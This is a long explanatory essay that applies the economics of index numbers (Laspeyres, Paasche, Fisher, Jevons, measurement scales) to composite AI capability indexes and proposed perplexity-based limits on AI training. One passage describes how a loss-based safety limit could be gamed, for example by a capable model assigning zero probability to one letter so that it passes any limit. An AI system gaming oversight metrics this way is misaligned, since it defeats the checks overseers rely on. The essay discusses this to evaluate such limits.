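# The index number problem and yearly growth figures for AI capability

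## The index number problem and the AI figures that share it

An index number is a single number that tracks the change in many unlike things relative to a base period. The best-known example is the consumer price index, which combines the price changes of bread, rent, haircuts and thousands of other items into one rate of inflation. Growth in real gross domestic product, a country's output with price changes taken out, is another. The index number problem is that several reasonable ways of combining the items give different figures from the same data. Companies and research groups that publish one figure for the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem, because they have to combine test results in coding, science, office work and other fields.

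People computed index numbers long before there was a theory of them. In 1707 William Fleetwood considered the case of an Oxford student who stood to lose a fellowship because of a fifteenth-century income cap of five pounds. He used old price records to work out how much the value of five pounds had changed in 260 years. In 1823 Joseph Lowe described the method that most price indices still follow in some form, as Diewert (2021) recounts in *Consumer Price Index Theory*. The compiler writes down a representative list of purchases, prices the whole list in two periods and divides the later cost by the earlier one. Economists call this list the basket, and the word also fits the set of tests that an AI index covers.

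### Why unlike goods need weights

A price relative is an item's later price divided by its earlier price, and a quantity relative is its later quantity divided by its earlier quantity. If an index covers one good, the index is that good's relative. If it covers two goods whose relatives differ, someone has to choose weights, which set how much each good's change counts in the total.

A compiler can't avoid weights by adding up the quantities, because the growth of the total depends on the units used to count them. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves of bread and 10 computers in one year, and 100 loaves and 40 computers in a later year. The total rises from 110 to 140, or 27%. If the bread is counted in half-loaves, the total rises from 210 to 240, or 14%, though the economy has made the same things. *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the United Nations rules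 for compiling national accounts, gives the example of 10 tonnes of coal and 20 tonnes of sugar, whose sum has no economic meaning. The same is true of 10 cars of one type and 20 of another, if the two types differ in quality.

Ragnar Frisch (1936), in *Annual Survey of General Economic Theory*, traced the whole index number problem to the lack of a common physical unit for the things being measured. He criticized a well-known illustration by the economist Irving Fisher, in which a loaf, a coal scuttle and a roll of cloth hang from one arm of a balance, and a purse on the other arm keeps it level. Each good's distance from the pivot represents its price. The "average price" is the distance at which all three goods could hang together and still keep the balance level. Frisch called this part of the picture dangerously misleading. The balance gives a neat average only because it treats a pound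 of bread as equal to a pound of coal, and goods have no such equivalence in economics.

Prices supply the missing common unit. A half-loaf costs half as much as a loaf, so the value of the bread, price times quantity, is the same whether one counts loaves or half-loaves, and dollar values can be added across goods. In a market system, according to the United Nations chapter, the relative prices of two goods should also reflect both what they cost to make and how useful they are to buyers. If a computer sells for as much as ten loaves, that is some evidence that a computer is worth ten loaves.

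### Bread and computers

The trouble is that prices change too. Here is the same economy with its prices filled in.

| | Earlier quantity | Earlier price | Later quantity | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 100 | $1 | 100 | $1 |
| Computers | 10 | $10 | 40 | $2.50 |

The quantity and price of bread have not changed. The number of computers has quadrupled, and the price of each has fallen to a quarter of what it was. How much has real output grown?

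One way to answer is to value both years' output at the earlier prices. The earlier output was worth 100 × $1 + 10 × $10 = $200. The later output would be worth 100 × $1 + 40 × $10 = $500, so output has grown by a factor of 2.5, or 150%. This is the Laspeyres index, which is weighted by the earlier period.

We can just as easily value both years at the later prices. The earlier output then comes to 100 × $1 + 10 × $2.50 = $125 and the later output to 100 × $1 + 40 × $2.50 = $200, so output has grown by a factor of 1.6, or 60%. This is the Paasche index, which uses the later period's prices as weights.

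Write p for price and q for quantity, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later, and let Σ mean "add up over all the goods". The formulas for quantities are then:

| Index | Formula | Here | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ | 500 / 200 = 2.5 | 150% |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ | 200 / 125 = 1.6 | 60% |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2 | 100% |

The first two formulas are named after Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche, who published them in German in 1871 and 1874. Both were writing about prices, where the roles are reversed, so a price index holds a basket of quantities fixed and lets the prices change. According to Diewert, Moritz Drobisch had written down both formulas slightly earlier, but he promoted a third so hard that later writers forgot his contribution.

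The 150% and 60% figures are both right about the year whose prices they use. Bread costs $1 in both years, so one can measure everything in loaves. In the earlier year a computer was worth ten loaves, so the thirty extra computers added 300 loaves to an economy worth 200, which is growth of 150%. In the later year a computer is worth two and a half loaves, so the thirty extra computers add 75 loaves to an earlier economy worth 125 at that valuation, which is growth of 60%. The United Nations chapter says of the two price formulas that both baskets are equally justifiable and neither formula is superior, and the same reasoning applies to comparing quantities.

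The gap comes from the kind of average each index uses, not from a shift in budgets. Buyers spend $100 on bread and $100 on computers in both years, so each good's share of spending stays at one half. The Laspeyres index equals the arithmetic mean of the quantity relatives, weighted by the earlier shares of spending, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5. The Paasche index equals the harmonic mean of the same relatives, weighted by the later shares, which gives 1 / (½ ÷ 1 + ½ ÷ 4) = 1.6. With the same weights, the harmonic mean is always lower unless all the relatives are equal. So two compilers can agree that bread and computers each count for half and still report growth of 150% and 60%.

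Total spending in the example is $200 in both years, so spending alone shows no growth. All of the real growth comes from the fall in prices, and the size of that fall also depends on the formula. The Laspeyres price index is 125/200 = 0.625, a fall of 37.5%, while the Paasche price index is 200/500 = 0.4, a fall of 60%. A price index multiplied by a quantity index should equal the change in spending, which here is a factor of 1. This holds if the Paasche price index is paired with the Laspeyres quantity index (0.4 × 2.5 = 1), or the Laspeyres price index with the Paasche quantity index (0.625 × 1.6 = 1). National accountants use this relationship when they divide the growth in spending by a price index to get real growth, so their choice of price formula also determines the growth rate.

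When an office needs a single figure, the usual compromise is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, which gives growth of 100%. The Fisher index also passes a consistency check: measuring from the later year back to the earlier one should exactly undo the growth measured forwards. The Laspeyres index fails this check. Measured backwards, it takes the later year as its base and gives 125/200 = 0.625, a fall of 37.5%, but undoing growth of 150% would take a fall of 60%. The Fisher index gives a factor of 2 forwards and ½ backwards. Diewert shows that it is the only average treating the Laspeyres and Paasche indices alike that passes, given the mild condition that doubling both indices doubles the average. Its practical drawback is that it needs data on the later period's spending, which statistical offices usually do not have in time.

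A better formula would not solve the index number problem. Frisch listed some properties that any sensible index should have. Changing the units used to measure one good should not change the index. The index should not go to zero or infinity because one price or quantity falls to zero. Measuring the change from one year to a second, and then from the second to a third, should give the same overall result as measuring it directly from the first to the third. Frisch proved that no reasonably smooth formula has all three properties if prices and quantities are treated as independent of each other.

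The choice of weights matters more when quantities grow at more uneven rates. If every quantity had doubled, all three indices would show 100% growth whatever the weights. The indices for bread and computers are far apart because the two quantities grew at very different rates. The Laspeyres figure is usually higher than the Paasche figure because buyers move towards whatever has become cheaper. The United Nations chapter notes that the order can reverse when firms that set their own prices shift output towards goods that have become more expensive. The statistician Arthur Bowley suggested in 1901 that a small gap between the two figures is nothing to worry about, and that when the gap is large they should be treated as the upper and lower limits of the answer. By that rule, bread and computers together grew by somewhere between 60% and 150%.

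### The AI figures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is often the share of tasks a model gets right. A composite capability index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Two such indexes are prominent.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on one fitted scale. The scale allows comparisons between models released years apart, even when no single benchmark stays hard enough to separate them all. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The figure for models of the older kind was 6 points a year.

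The company Artificial Analysis uses a more familiar method, the weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index covers nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and a general category) and gives each category 25% of the weight.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and since May 2026 has carried a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The time horizon is not a composite of many fields, so anyone who quotes its growth as the growth rate of AI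 in general in effect gives those three fields nearly all the weight.

AI abilities in different fields are at least as uneven as bread and computers. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The choice of weights and formula affects an index most when its components are this uneven.

Unlike goods, AI domains have no prices or countable quantities, so the bread and computers table can't be filled in for coding and science. A benchmark score of 40% is not a quantity of 40 units of coding ability, since the score depends on how hard the tasks are and can't exceed 100%. There are no separate prices for coding and science either, because a customer pays for the model as a whole.

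The makers of AI indexes have to choose their own scales. One of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, a set of office projects, produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons between models' work. To combine that rating with the other scores, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, and it may change those figures as models improve. Epoch AI chose the units of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and it says absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the framework behind the ECI, describes even the idea that one number can capture a model's capability as "over-simplified".

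AI services as a whole do have prices, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses them to build a price index that adjusts for how capable each model is. But the capability figures in that index come from benchmark scores too, on a scale whose starting point and unit are arbitrary. Neither choice affects the price index, but estimates of how fast capability itself is growing do depend on them.

The warning from economics applies fully to AI figures, but the remedies that rely on prices need more care. Frisch held that arguments about the best formula or the most correct weights must stay "vague and indeterminate" until someone defines what the index means, so the first step is to decide what the figure should measure. The second is to set the scale, because a weight of 25% on coding has no definite meaning until it is clear what a point of coding is. The weights come next, and then the formula,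 including how far strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Tests become less useful over time and models gain abilities that no earlier test covered, so the compiler must also link old series to new ones and adjust for quality before calculating a yearly growth rate. A reader judging someone else's growth figure can follow the same order and check what its makers chose at each step.

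## Deciding what the figure is meant to measure

Besides pricing a fixed basket, economists have three main ways of defining what an index number measures. *Econometric Perspectives on Economic Measurement* (2018), a research paper from Australia's central bank, lists them as the economic, test and stochastic approaches. All three date from the 1920s or earlier, and Diewert (2013), in *Irving Fisher and Index Number Theory*, describes them as still in use. AI indexes divide along the same lines. The choice matters because the same year of AI development can look like rapid progress under one definition and no progress under another.

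### The cost of reaching the same standard

In 1924 the Russian economist Alexander Konüs proposed that a price index should track the cost of keeping the same standard of living. A household may be equally happy with several lists of purchases, and when prices change it can switch to whichever is now cheapest. If C(u, p) is the least it must spend to reach living standard u at prices p, then the true cost-of-living index when prices change from p₀ to p₁ is C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀).

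In the bread and computers example, the buyers can be treated as one household that spends half its money on each good whatever the prices are. The simplest description of such a household is that its living standard depends on the number of loaves multiplied by the number of computers. When the price of a computer falls to $2.50, the household's old list of 100 loaves and 10 computers costs $125 instead of $200. But 50 loaves and 20 computers give the same living standard, since both lists multiply to 1,000, and they cost only $100. The cost of living has therefore halved, while the Laspeyres price index, which assumes that the household sticks to its old list, shows a fall of only 37.5%.

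The weak point is that nobody can observe a standard of living, so the figure of one half depends on an assumption about how well computers can substitute for bread. A household that could not substitute at all would need the full $125.

For AI, the natural counterpart of a living standard is a given amount of work done to a given quality. Suppose a company pays freelancers $100 per project for ten projects, and then an AI system appears that can do three of them equally well for $5 each. The lowest cost of getting all ten done falls by 28.5%, from $1,000 to $715. If the next system can do six at the same price, the cost falls to $430. Two benchmarks come close to this idea. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from professional occupations, and the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects. Because the tasks resemble paid work, a compiler can estimate what each one is worth,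 which also makes GDPval a possible source of weights.

An index of this kind has a clear meaning, but it covers only work that somebody already pays for. It also depends on the compiler's standard for acceptable work. A system that gets every project nine-tenths right may save the company nothing, so the index could stay flat through years of improvement and then jump.

### Properties that a good formula should have

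The American economist Irving Fisher took a different approach in *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922). He drew up tests that a sensible formula should pass and checked many formulas against them. His book appeared during a dispute, from about 1920 to 1925, that also involved Arthur Bowley, Francis Edgeworth, Wesley Mitchell and others. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s*, call these years the liveliest in the subject's history.

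Reasonable tests of an index formula can conflict. An example with just two goods, bread and computers, shows why no formula can meet all three of Frisch's tests, which concern units, zero prices and comparisons through a middle year.

One formula is the geometric mean of the price relatives, √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. It gives the same answer whatever units the goods are measured in and whichever middle year the comparison is chained through. But if computers became free, the index would be zero, even though bread still cost $1.

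Adding up the prices avoids that problem. The index is then (1 + 2.50) / (1 + 10) = 0.32, and it stays above zero if computers become free. But if the compiler lists bread at $12 a dozen instead of $1 a loaf, the same formula gives 14.50 / 22 = 0.66, and the measured fall shrinks from 68% to 34%.

The Fisher index handles both problems but fails when the comparison goes through a middle year. Suppose the price of a computer returns to $10 in a third year, when people buy 20 of them. Every price is back where it started, so comparing the first and third years directly shows no change. Calculated year by year, the Fisher index first halves and then rises by a factor of 2.24. Multiplying the two steps gives 1.12, or 12% inflation.

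Two requirements for an AI leaderboard seem reasonable but conflict. The units of one benchmark should not affect the result, and a zero on one benchmark should not wipe out a model's strengths elsewhere. A plain average of scores fails the first requirement. Artificial Analysis divides one of its ratings by 2,000 before averaging, and if it divided by 1,000 instead, a gap between two models on that benchmark would count twice as much. Comparing geometric means removes the effect of the divisor, but any model that scores zero on a new, hard benchmark then gets zero overall. Tests like these help a designer see how a formula behaves in awkward cases, but the designer still has to decide what the number should measure.

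### One common movement plus noise

The stochastic approach goes back to the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who in the 1860s wanted to know how far new gold discoveries had lowered the value of money. On this view, every price is affected by one common cause, such as the amount of money in circulation, and also by accidents of its own, such as a bad harvest. Each price relative is then a noisy measurement of the same thing:

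ln(p₁/p₀) = b + error

Here b is the common rate of inflation, on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are random and independent, averaging over many goods cancels them out, and the best estimate of b is the mean of the logarithms of the price relatives. Exponentiating that mean gives the geometric mean of the price relatives, now called the Jevons index. Edgeworth became the leading advocate of this approach.

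Diewert considers the Jevons index much better than a simple arithmetic mean of the price relatives, because it gives consistent answers forwards and backwards in time. But he finds a "fatal flaw" in both, because they count every good equally. If the economy of bread and computers also includes matches, on which people spend almost nothing, and the price of matches quadruples, the price relatives for bread, computers and matches are 1, 0.25 and 4. Their geometric mean is exactly 1, so the Jevons index shows no change in prices, although computers, which take up half of all spending, have become 75% cheaper.

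John Maynard Keynes thought the problem went beyond the choice of weights. In *A Treatise on Money* (1930), he wrote that "Jevons was pursuing a mirage." The theory of errors assumes that one observation's distance from the true value has no influence on the others. But prices affect one another. If the price of coal rises, households have less to spend on everything else, by an amount that depends on how much coal they buy. Changes in relative prices are therefore part of what happens in an economy, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Keynes concluded that price levels exist only for particular baskets, suited to particular purposes, and that no general price level lies behind the individual prices. He also complained of a popular belief that any index covering a fairly wide range of prices would give much the same result as any other.

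### Is general capability a mirage?

Indexes of general AI capability repeat Jevons's reasoning. Their makers assume that each model has one underlying ability and that its benchmark scores are imperfect readings of it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for instance, the researchers built a mathematics index by fitting this formula to models' answers:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

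The function σ turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's ability, b is now the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. This formula belongs to item response theory, a family of methods on which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also based. Anything θ can't explain, such as a model being unusually good at chess, becomes part of the error.

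This improves on Jevons in one respect, since the tests don't all count equally. But each test's weight depends on how well it tracks the common ability. If progress on legal work were largely unrelated to progress on other tasks, a legal benchmark would have little influence on the index, however many lawyers used the models.

Keynes's point about independence applies quite well to AI. Epoch AI compared four measures and found that three of them, the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools. The researchers suggest that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, at such conditions.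 They also point out that the measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and AI companies have deliberately sought improvement.

If that explanation is right, the gap between the fields results from decisions about training, and an index that treats it as random scatter discards some of the most useful information. Fields may also compete as Keynes's goods do, because computing power used for coding is not available for anything else. The evidence for the explanation is not conclusive, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

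I think the charge of chasing a mirage is harder to make stick.

Bread and coal are linked only by the money that buys them, whereas a model's benchmark scores all come from the same system, and better training can raise many of them at once. Scores are correlated enough across benchmarks to be useful in forecasting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested the first principal component, the single combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, as an intermediate step in predicting how AI agents would perform, and checked its forecasting methods against past results. A latent ability can be useful for forecasting even if it is only a statistical summary.

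Such a check covers only tests like the ones already in the basket. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. That is close to the belief Keynes attacked, that one broad index is as good as another. The assumption does little harm while all the fields advance together. Once they advance at different rates, a subset heavy in mathematics will show an acceleration that a subset of WeirdML-like tasks won't. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI with internal benchmarks added, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. It is safest to read an ECI score as Keynes read a price index, as a fact about one particular basket.

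### Log-perplexity as a target

In late 2026 two AI companies disagreed in public about what a single measure of progress should track. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of ln 2, or about 0.69.

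Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from this one process of prediction. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to agree on "common limits", based on it and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage from the proposal that predicts further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

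In the stochastic approach, Jevons tried to infer a common cause from many prices. Pachocki takes this a step further by proposing to measure the supposed common cause directly. The arithmetic is also similar. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens, and every token counts equally, whether it is a closing bracket or the key step of a calculation.

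Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. His examples are models with nearly the same loss and very different scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported these figures from his post:

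| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3 as measured by loss, but it gained 22 points on the capability index, more than the 20 that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public scale. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost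 entirely from later stages of training.

Kaplan's examples show that loss leaves out something large, but not that the capability index is the correct measure. The index has the weaknesses of any latent-ability index, and some of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 probably reflects the emphasis on mathematics and coding. A model with lower loss also doesn't always give more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this mathematically for perplexity. Suppose one model answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly with 90% confidence, but gives the right answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.1%. Its average loss is 0.79. A second model that gets only eight right, and is always 60% confident, has a lower average loss of 0.59.

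The better measure depends on the purpose. Pachocki wants a warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet, and a measure taken before reinforcement learning begins can give one early. Someone who wants to know how much more useful this year's models are than last year's needs a measure taken after all training is done.

### Tokens as units

A separate objection to per-token loss is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's method splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss per token is 1.0. If the other's splits it into 125, the loss per token is 0.8, and the second model appears better only because its tokens are smaller. As in the half-loaf problem, per-token loss fails the test that units should not matter.

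According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. O'Shei (2026) adds, in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, that a model's vocabulary size and the choice of text also change the figure. Even one company's series may be affected. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new method of splitting text that it adopted with GPT-4o.

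Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for tokens is not hard, and they have a point, because whoever compiles the figures can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. The two companies would still be measuring loss on different text, since each uses its own private code. Anthropic's Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, which at face value would put it far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan accepts comparisons of the shapes of the two curves but not of their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of text for all the companies. They also note that Pachocki himself lists comparison between companies among the difficulties.

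A figure used as a limit also has to be hard to game. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would fall within any limit. A geometric mean breaks down in the same way when one price falls to zero. That trick would be easy to spot, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that making loss look worse does almost no harm to a company's business, because customers don't buy pretraining loss. A company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

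Kaplan proposes using several measures. He would keep loss as an early warning and track a capability index after training is complete. He would also test whether models can evade monitoring and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

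## Choosing a scale on which progress can be measured

Economists rarely argue about scales, because the things they count have a true zero. Zero loaves means no bread, and a rise from 100 loaves to 150 is 50% growth whether the compiler counts in loaves, half-loaves or tonnes. A benchmark score of zero means only that a model solved none of the tasks chosen for the test. A compiler of AI figures therefore has to decide which version of the scores to calculate growth from, a choice that price statistics rarely require.

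### Order, equal steps and a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Stevens classified scales by how far one can alter the numbers without changing what they mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. An interval scale also has equal steps. The gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C, and the gaps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But the zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same rise increases the Fahrenheit reading by 36%. A ratio scale, such as weight, price or time in minutes, has equal steps and a true zero, so only the unit is open to choice.

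| Scale | Changes that keep the meaning | Example | What it can answer about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Place on a leaderboard | Which model is better |
| Interval | y = ax + b, with a above 0 | Degrees Celsius | Whether progress sped up |
| Ratio | y = ax, with a above 0 | Loaves, minutes | By what percentage it grew |

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this scheme to AI and gives a capability score from item response theory as its example of an interval scale. Growth in such a score can be stated as "12 points a year" but not as "12% a year".

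A raw benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of tasks solved, since 20% is twice as many tasks as 10%, but it is harder to infer ability from that number. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, but the score doesn't show whether the model became much better at mathematics or picked up one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Sometimes it is even unclear which of two models is better. One of Google's Gemini 3 models appeared to solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra, harder tier, and another about 60% and 5%.

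### 50%, 75%, 90%

Suppose a family of models scores 50% on a test one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 75% | 90% | Up 25 points, then 15 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 25% | 10% | Down by a half, then by 60% |
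| Odds | 1 | 3 | 9 | Tripled, then tripled |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | Up 1.1, then 1.1 |

Progress slowed when measured by scores, sped up when measured by failure rates, and held steady when measured by odds or log-odds. Each measure can be calculated exactly from any other, so more results from the same test could not show which one is right.

In games such as chess, each player can be given a strength such that doubling it doubles the odds of beating any opponent. This is a ratio scale, and it fits chess well because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. For tests, *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports that some researchers think it is meaningful to say one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly are twice another's. Others reply that the ability scale in a fitted statistical model is only a convenience, because any transformation that keeps the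 order gives an equally valid model. These views are compatible if the first is about answering questions and the second about the ability behind the answers. An AI model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but hardly anyone would call it a thousand times better at programming.

Odds are also too sensitive to small differences when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 300 questions, going from 150 right to 225 triples the odds. Going from 297 right to 299 also triples them, and that change could depend on two questions with wrong answer keys. At 100% the odds are infinite. Epoch AI and *The Price of Intelligence* therefore both move perfect scores down to 99.9% and zeros up to 0.1%. Epoch AI also leaves a model out of its index unless at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%.

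### A published growth rate, recomputed

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) estimates how much companies could gain from AI. Its capability index is a weighted average of the best published scores in seven benchmark domains, each between 0 and 1. The index rose from 0.520 in 2022 to 0.748 in 2024, or to 0.741 after smoothing. Barr puts the improvement at about 21% a year, which matches half of the smoothed two-year percentage rise. Compounding, the usual method for growth rates, gives a slightly lower figure, but changing the scale would affect it far more.

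| Scale | 2022 | 2024 | Compound growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.520 | 0.748 | 20% |
| Odds | 1.08 | 2.97 | 66% |
| Log-odds | 0.08 | 1.09 | 269% |

The last figure is meaningless because it is a percentage taken on an interval scale. Log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, and the composite started just above that. If it had started at 0.49, the starting value would have been negative and there would have been no growth rate. The other two figures are arithmetically correct, but a reader who takes "20% a year" to mean that AI became 20% more capable implicitly assumes that an average score is a ratio scale for capability.

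The figure of 66% may mislead because it treats the average as if it were the score on one test. Suppose two benchmark scores rise from 20% and 80% to 52% and 98%. Their average goes from 50% to 75%, so its odds triple. But the odds on the first test rise by a factor of 4.3 and on the second by a factor of 12.3, a geometric mean of 7.3. Anyone who prefers odds therefore has to convert each score before averaging.

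The choice of scale matters especially for projections. Barr projects growth of 20% a year for the three years after 2024, which would take the raw average to 1.29, although it can't exceed 1. Growth of 66% a year in the odds over the same period would give a score of 0.93. Barr plans to drop benchmarks that models have nearly mastered and link in harder ones so the index can keep rising. The index would then no longer be an average score that a reader could look up.

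### How the Epoch index fixes the size of a step

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to get past bounded scores. It combines 41 benchmarks by means of one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark change as capability passes its difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped logistic curve. The formula has the same form as the one behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

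Rearranging the equation shows where the size of a step comes from:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. One extra point of capability adds α to it, whether the model starts at 10% or at 90%. Equal gains in log-odds on a benchmark are therefore equal gains in capability on this index, and the family that scored 50%, 75% and 90% would be making steady progress.

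The number of ECI points needed for a given improvement on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The ECI therefore cannot be converted into a single growth rate of odds that holds across benchmarks.

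The equation does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Percentage rises on the scale are therefore meaningless, because they depend on where the zero is set. In the first version of the framework, Epoch AI set the zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a rise of 46%. The current scale fixes the two models at 130 and 150, a rise of 15%.

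Epoch AI started from the idea that a score rises in a straight line with capability from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side, then used an S-curve because the corners are probably smooth in practice. With the straight line, the model family gains 25 units and then 15, so its progress slows down. The data give little reason to prefer either shape, since the two explain about 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. The shapes differ less over the whole index than on one test, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of another, where the S-curve is almost straight.

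### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, starts with two graphs. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizon rises ever more steeply. The essay argues that they are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

For a test score to measure general capability, it has to reflect the skill the test was meant to capture, and that skill has to reflect general capability. Even if both relationships are loose, the model with the higher score is probably the better one, but the size of the gap is informative only if both are almost exact.

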